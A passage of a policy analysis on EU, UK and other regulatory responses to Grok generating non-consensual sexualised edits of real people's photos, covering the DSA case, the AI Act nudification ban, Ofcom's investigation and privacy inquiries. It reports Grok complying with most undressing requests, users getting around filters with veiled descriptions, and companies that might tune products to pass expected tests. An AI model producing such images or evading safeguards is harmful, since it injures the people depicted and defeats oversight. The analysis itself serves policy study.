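The case was still open on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle (2026) called it a critical test of the law in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. An earlier case against X, over deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, began in December 2023 and ended in a €120 million fine two years later. At the same pace, the Grok case would end in early 2028. The Commission can also end the case by accepting commitments from X. While the case is open, national regulators can't pursue X over the same suspected breaches, because opening a formal case removes their power to do so, as PPC Land's *Europe confronts X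 over Grok risks* explains.

Vergnolle, a legal scholar, read the three annual risk reports that X has published under the DSA and found that none mentions Grok as a risk. In one report, X calls CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but still rates the risk of its spread on the platform as low. X's discussion of protecting minors mostly covers age checks and limits on what minors can access, which do not protect a girl whose photo someone else edits.

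Vergnolle finds that Grok comes in three variants and argues that it is either part of X's service or a "related system", which X also has to assess. She therefore rejects the claim, which X might make, that Grok is a separate service from another company and doesn't belong in X's reports. Her argument is very strong for the public account, which posts on X, and for the editing button, which X built into its own posts. It is harder to apply to a website that people can use without opening X.

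A ruling in her favour would stop platforms from leaving an integrated AI out of their reports, but it wouldn't guarantee that the reports are honest. X assessed the spread of CSAM and concluded that its controls were adequate, so it might have reached the same conclusion about Grok. The duty works only if the Commission is willing to reject a bad assessment before harm occurs, and it opened its case on Grok only after the harm had occurred.

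### What the AI Act bans

On 2 December 2026, the EU began applying a ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images. The ban is part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which was amended in July according to a Future of Life Institute page. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the wording. Companies may not sell, launch or use an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of the person in "sexually explicit activities", without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

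Taken alone, this could prohibit almost any capable image model, since somebody can usually make it produce a nude eventually. A further paragraph therefore limits the ban to three situations:

- The provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, intends it to make such material.
- The provider doesn't intend this, but the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.
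- A deployer, meaning an organisation or professional who uses the system, uses it for the purpose of making such material.

A general-purpose image tool with weak safeguards is therefore covered, even if its maker never advertised it for undressing people. The test includes the system's design, training and "user-facing functionalities", so a one-click editing button could count against a company because it makes abuse easier to foresee.

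The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, lists possible safeguards in its preamble. Most apply to the model or the filters around it: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, writing safe prompts, controlling outputs and classifying content. The list also includes usage restrictions, detection of abuse and a way to report it. It doesn't matter who sees the picture, so a company can't defend itself by pointing out that its app shows each nude only to the person who asked for it.

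Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. There is no numerical threshold, so in practice regulators may be able to use competitors as a benchmark. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all refused the requests in the Reuters test, so a company whose chatbot complied with most of them would struggle to call its safeguards state of the art. The standard also covers foreseeable ways around the safeguards. A provider that learns users are getting nudes through veiled descriptions has to respond, but only with measures reasonable for its system.

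#### Open models

The position of open-weight models is less clear. The ban applies to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as only a component of a system. But the preamble allows for "open-source releases" when it discusses which corrections a provider can reasonably make, so lawmakers evidently expected the ban to cover some of them. The ban would probably cover an image program that anyone can download and immediately use to digitally undress people. If a model can do this only after someone retrains it, its developer has a good argument that the retraining is a significant technical modification. Installing a free add-on, which takes a minute, falls somewhere between the two, and many people on 4chan make their images this way.

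Regulators can more easily reach the operator of a nudification site because the operator supplies the finished system, regardless of who trained the model, and plainly intends it to undress people.

#### Bikinis, hijabs and old photographs

The preamble defines intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area and anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. It expressly excludes realistic, partly nude pictures in which these aren't visible. Most bikini edits are therefore legal under the ban, although one with a thong might not be. A picture that removes a woman's hijab or adds bruises to her face is also legal under the ban.

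This is a large omission for harassment. If the ban had been in force in December 2025, it would probably have covered only a minority of the images that caused the scandal, because most seem to have shown people in underwear or swimwear. Minnesota's law, as the state interprets it, would cover many of the rest.

The narrow scope lets clothes shops keep their try-on tools and restricts satirists only a little. Under the preamble, realism depends on the person's face, voice or body, not the scene, so a lifelike nude image of a minister is banned even in an impossible setting, while a cartoon of her is not. The EU also relies on the narrow scope to justify restricting free expression. The federal court in Minnesota has postponed the question of whether such restrictions are justified.

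The ban also doesn't cover edits to an already intimate picture that expose nothing new. Improving the contrast of a leaked nude or changing its background, for example, doesn't count as "manipulating" it. Anyone who shares the picture can still be punished under other laws.

#### The people who make the pictures

The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so a man who uses one at home to digitally undress a colleague in a photo is mostly a matter for criminal law. The ban mainly affects suppliers, who are fewer and easier to find.

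Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower, as Jarovsky notes. A nudification business that qualifies as a small company and has €5 million in turnover could be fined at most €350,000. That is a serious penalty, but a profitable site might survive it, and a regulator first has to find the site's operator.

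### The first day of the ban

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still reachable from Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. About five sixths of their traffic therefore came from outside the EU, where the ban gives them no reason to stop. A year earlier, Indicator counted more than 10 million visits to ten leading sites. If the two counts are comparable, visits more than tripled in a year, though the list of sites may have changed.

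One morning is far too early to judge a law. The sites mostly try to comply by asking users to tick a box or dismiss a warning confirming that the person in the photo consented. For systems intended to make intimate images, the preamble calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent, which a checkbox ticked by the abuser can't provide.

Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman, to avoid using a real person. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing the woman without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The test can't prove that the sites broke the law, because the ban protects identifiable people and this woman didn't exist. A site could claim that it recognised the picture as synthetic. That seems unlikely, but an outsider can't rule it out without uploading a real person's photo.

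National authorities and the Commission's AI Office will enforce the ban, and victims can complain to them or go to court. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that on the first day, the Commission also used the DSA to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about nudification apps on their services. Questioning these companies may matter more than fining the sites, because a site abroad can ignore a European regulator but Apple and Google can't, and they supply many of the sites' visitors. Mantzarlis found that the sites also still depended on Cloudflare and Google to operate.

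Shultz and colleagues think the EU should go further and require payment firms, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. They argue that the DSA's strongest duties apply to the largest platforms, while most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites. The claim about small sites wasn't true in early January 2026, when X produced far more sexualised fakes than the biggest dedicated sites did, but it may well be true of explicit videos.

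### Whether Grok's own app is still in a gap

In January 2026, AI Forensics pointed out that the DSA's strictest duties covered X but not Grok's own app and website, which were more permissive. xAI could restrict the public account to satisfy the Commission and leave the app unchanged, and it largely did so.

The AI Act now covers nude and sexually explicit images from any provider on the European market, whatever its size and whether or not the images are public. xAI risks a fine if a plain request to Grok's website still produces a realistic nude of a real woman.

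The gap remains for bikini pictures. X has to assess the risk they pose in its replies, but the website has no equivalent duty unless the Commission accepts that the standalone Grok is a system related to X. Even then, X's duty would probably cover only pictures that end up on X. If someone made a degrading picture on the website and emailed it to the victim's employer, neither law would cover it, so long as it showed no intimate parts.

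### Ofcom's investigation of X

The Online Safety Act, Britain's counterpart to the DSA, requires platforms to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, take proportionate measures to prevent that, and remove such content swiftly once they know about it. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), a case page from Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, confirms that these duties cover intimate image abuse and CSAM and took effect in March 2025, nine months before the flood on X.

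Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened its investigation a week later. One of its questions is whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). Adding a button that let strangers edit people's photos seems to be such a change.

When X restricted the Grok account in mid-January, Ofcom (2026) welcomed the news but kept investigating what had gone wrong. According to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom then announced a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok for February and March, in which its staff would use their own accounts and devices. This method is sensible because it lets a regulator see what an ordinary user gets, without relying on the company's description of its own safeguards.

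In October 2026, Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X, setting aside the questions about children's access to concentrate on illegal content. It had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography that should have been behind an age check, and X fixed this at once. The fix was the main improvement Ofcom had announced after nine months, but Ofcom acknowledged that the problem had no direct connection to the reports about Grok images that had prompted the investigation.

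Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional decision on those images. It said it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw, or internet providers to block the site.

Ofcom got faster results on illegal hate and terrorist content. X made public commitments in May, and by October it had met the agreed targets for reviewing reports more quickly, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), although Ofcom still had serious concerns about how well X removed the content. A similar agreement on Grok, with a published target for how often it refuses to undress people, might have protected women sooner than a formal decision will. But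 X might have met the target and left the rest of the problem alone, as it seems to have done with hate content.

### The private chatbot and its user in British law

Ofcom faced the same gap that AI Forensics had seen in the EU. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate whether the standalone Grok had created illegal images. The Online Safety Act covers search engines, publishers of pornography, and services where users encounter each other's content. If a chatbot makes a picture without searching the web and users can't share it with one another on the service, the Act applies only if the picture is pornographic, and then requires only an age check.

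Under those rules, a private chatbot could make a fake nude of a woman for any adult who proved his age, and Ofcom could not act against the company for making it. Ofcom said that any change was up to the government and Parliament, and that ministers had promised to look at chatbots.

Criminal law covers part of the gap by applying to the user. Sharing an intimate image without consent, or threatening to, was already a crime, whether or not AI made the image. Since 6 February 2026 it has also been unlawful to create or request one. Joshua Stilman would have broken such a law before he sent his first threat, but he would not yet have broken the American Take It Down Act. The ban on requests also matters on 4chan, where one person usually supplies a photo and another makes the nude image from it.

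An offence of this kind has to work mainly by deterrence, because the police won't learn about most pictures that stay on someone's phone. It may deter a casual abuser who has never thought of a bikini edit as a crime, but only if he hears about the law and thinks it covers what he is doing.

The British government announced in December 2025 that it would also ban nudification tools. A ban on supplying them complements the creation offence, since a court can convict the seller of a tool without identifying each customer. Like the EU's ban, it would be hard to enforce against sites abroad. It would also be unclear whether the ban covered general-purpose chatbots, unless it treated weak safeguards as a form of supply, as the AI Act does.

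Britain's new rules require platforms to take down AI-made intimate images within 48 hours, the same period as in the United States, according to Shultz and colleagues. Neither the DSA nor the AI Act's new ban sets a deadline. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce safeguards against the spread of such images. One such safeguard is to compare uploads with digital fingerprints of images that victims have reported. This spares victims from reporting every copy, but it can't stop a new edit, which has no fingerprint yet.

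### Privacy regulators

Privacy law applies to the original photo, whether or not the edited result is explicit. A recognisable picture of a woman is her personal data, and a company needs a lawful reason to feed it into an AI model. In principle, privacy law could therefore cover the bikini and hijab edits that the AI Act leaves out, and it applies to Grok's app as much as to X.

Britain's Information Commissioner opened an investigation of X and xAI on 3 February. It covers the development and deployment of Grok, including whether the companies used personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which is X's lead privacy regulator in the EU because the company's European base is in Dublin, opened an inquiry the same month.

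Canada's privacy commissioner published findings on Grok in June 2026. He had not yet seen evidence that xAI's new limits worked, and WIRED's findings that month gave him good reason for caution. Canada's federal privacy law lets him recommend changes and take a company to court, but he cannot fine it himself.

Privacy law was written for databases. It can require a company to have a lawful basis and suitable safeguards, but it gives little guidance on which edits a chatbot should refuse. A regulator also has to decide who is responsible when a user uploads someone else's photo, and the user and the company can each plausibly blame the other.

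### Blocking Grok

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines acted fastest, blocking Grok in January 2026 before the Commission had opened its case. All three restored access within weeks, after promises of better safeguards.

A government can block a product without establishing which layer failed, and the block puts immediate commercial pressure on the company. It also cuts off everyone who was using Grok for something else, and people can get around it with software that disguises their location. The main problem is that the three governments lifted their blocks in exchange for promises, while Reuters found in its retest at the end of January that Grok's private chatbot still complied with most requests. A government could keep the block until its own testers had tried the product, which would take days.

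### Before launch, in use and after a complaint

The table compares when each rule applies.

| Rule | Before launch | Once people use the product | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | The platform assesses and reduces the risks of important new features | It reassesses them yearly and removes illegal content after notice | Grok case open |
| AI Act ban | The provider installs adequate safeguards | It corrects misuse that it sees or that others report | In force since 2 December |
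| Online Safety Act | The platform updates its risk assessment before significant changes | It limits illegal content and removes it quickly | X case open |
| British creation offence | No duty on the company | Police can prosecute the user | In force since 6 February |
| Privacy law | The company needs a lawful basis and safeguards | Regulators investigate and can require or recommend changes | Canadian findings published |
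| National blocks | No duty on the company | The government cuts off access | Lifted |

The Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act regulate design before launch, at least formally. The AI Act ban also applies before launch, but it depends on a product's outputs, so a company may choose any interface if the system reliably doesn't produce the prohibited pictures. The British offence and the national blocks apply only after somebody has done something wrong.

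These differences in timing hardly mattered in Grok's case, because every regulator acted after the images had appeared. Under both European platform laws, the company assesses its own feature, and no regulator has to test or approve it first. X could therefore launch the editing button without showing anyone what happened when a stranger used it on a woman's photo, even though a few people testing it on their own pictures would have found out in an afternoon.

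Regulators could require such a test for features that let people edit photos of others, and ask for the results before launch. This would delay some harmless products. Companies would also learn to pass whatever test they expected, so regulators would have to vary the requests and keep some secret. But the requirement would be a small burden compared with a general licensing system, and it would give regulators results they could check instead of a company's opinion of its risks.

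Testing matters most for private tools. The AI Act now covers pictures that only the user sees, but regulators who wait for complaints will find public products first and may never find private ones.

Regulators could run their own checks, as Ofcom did on X, but these need photos of real people. Mantzarlis suggests a protected testing scheme using photos people have donated for the purpose. For CSAM, the European Union allows testers to check whether a system complies with the ban only where national law gives them a defence, so whether they can run the most important tests still depends on the country they work in.
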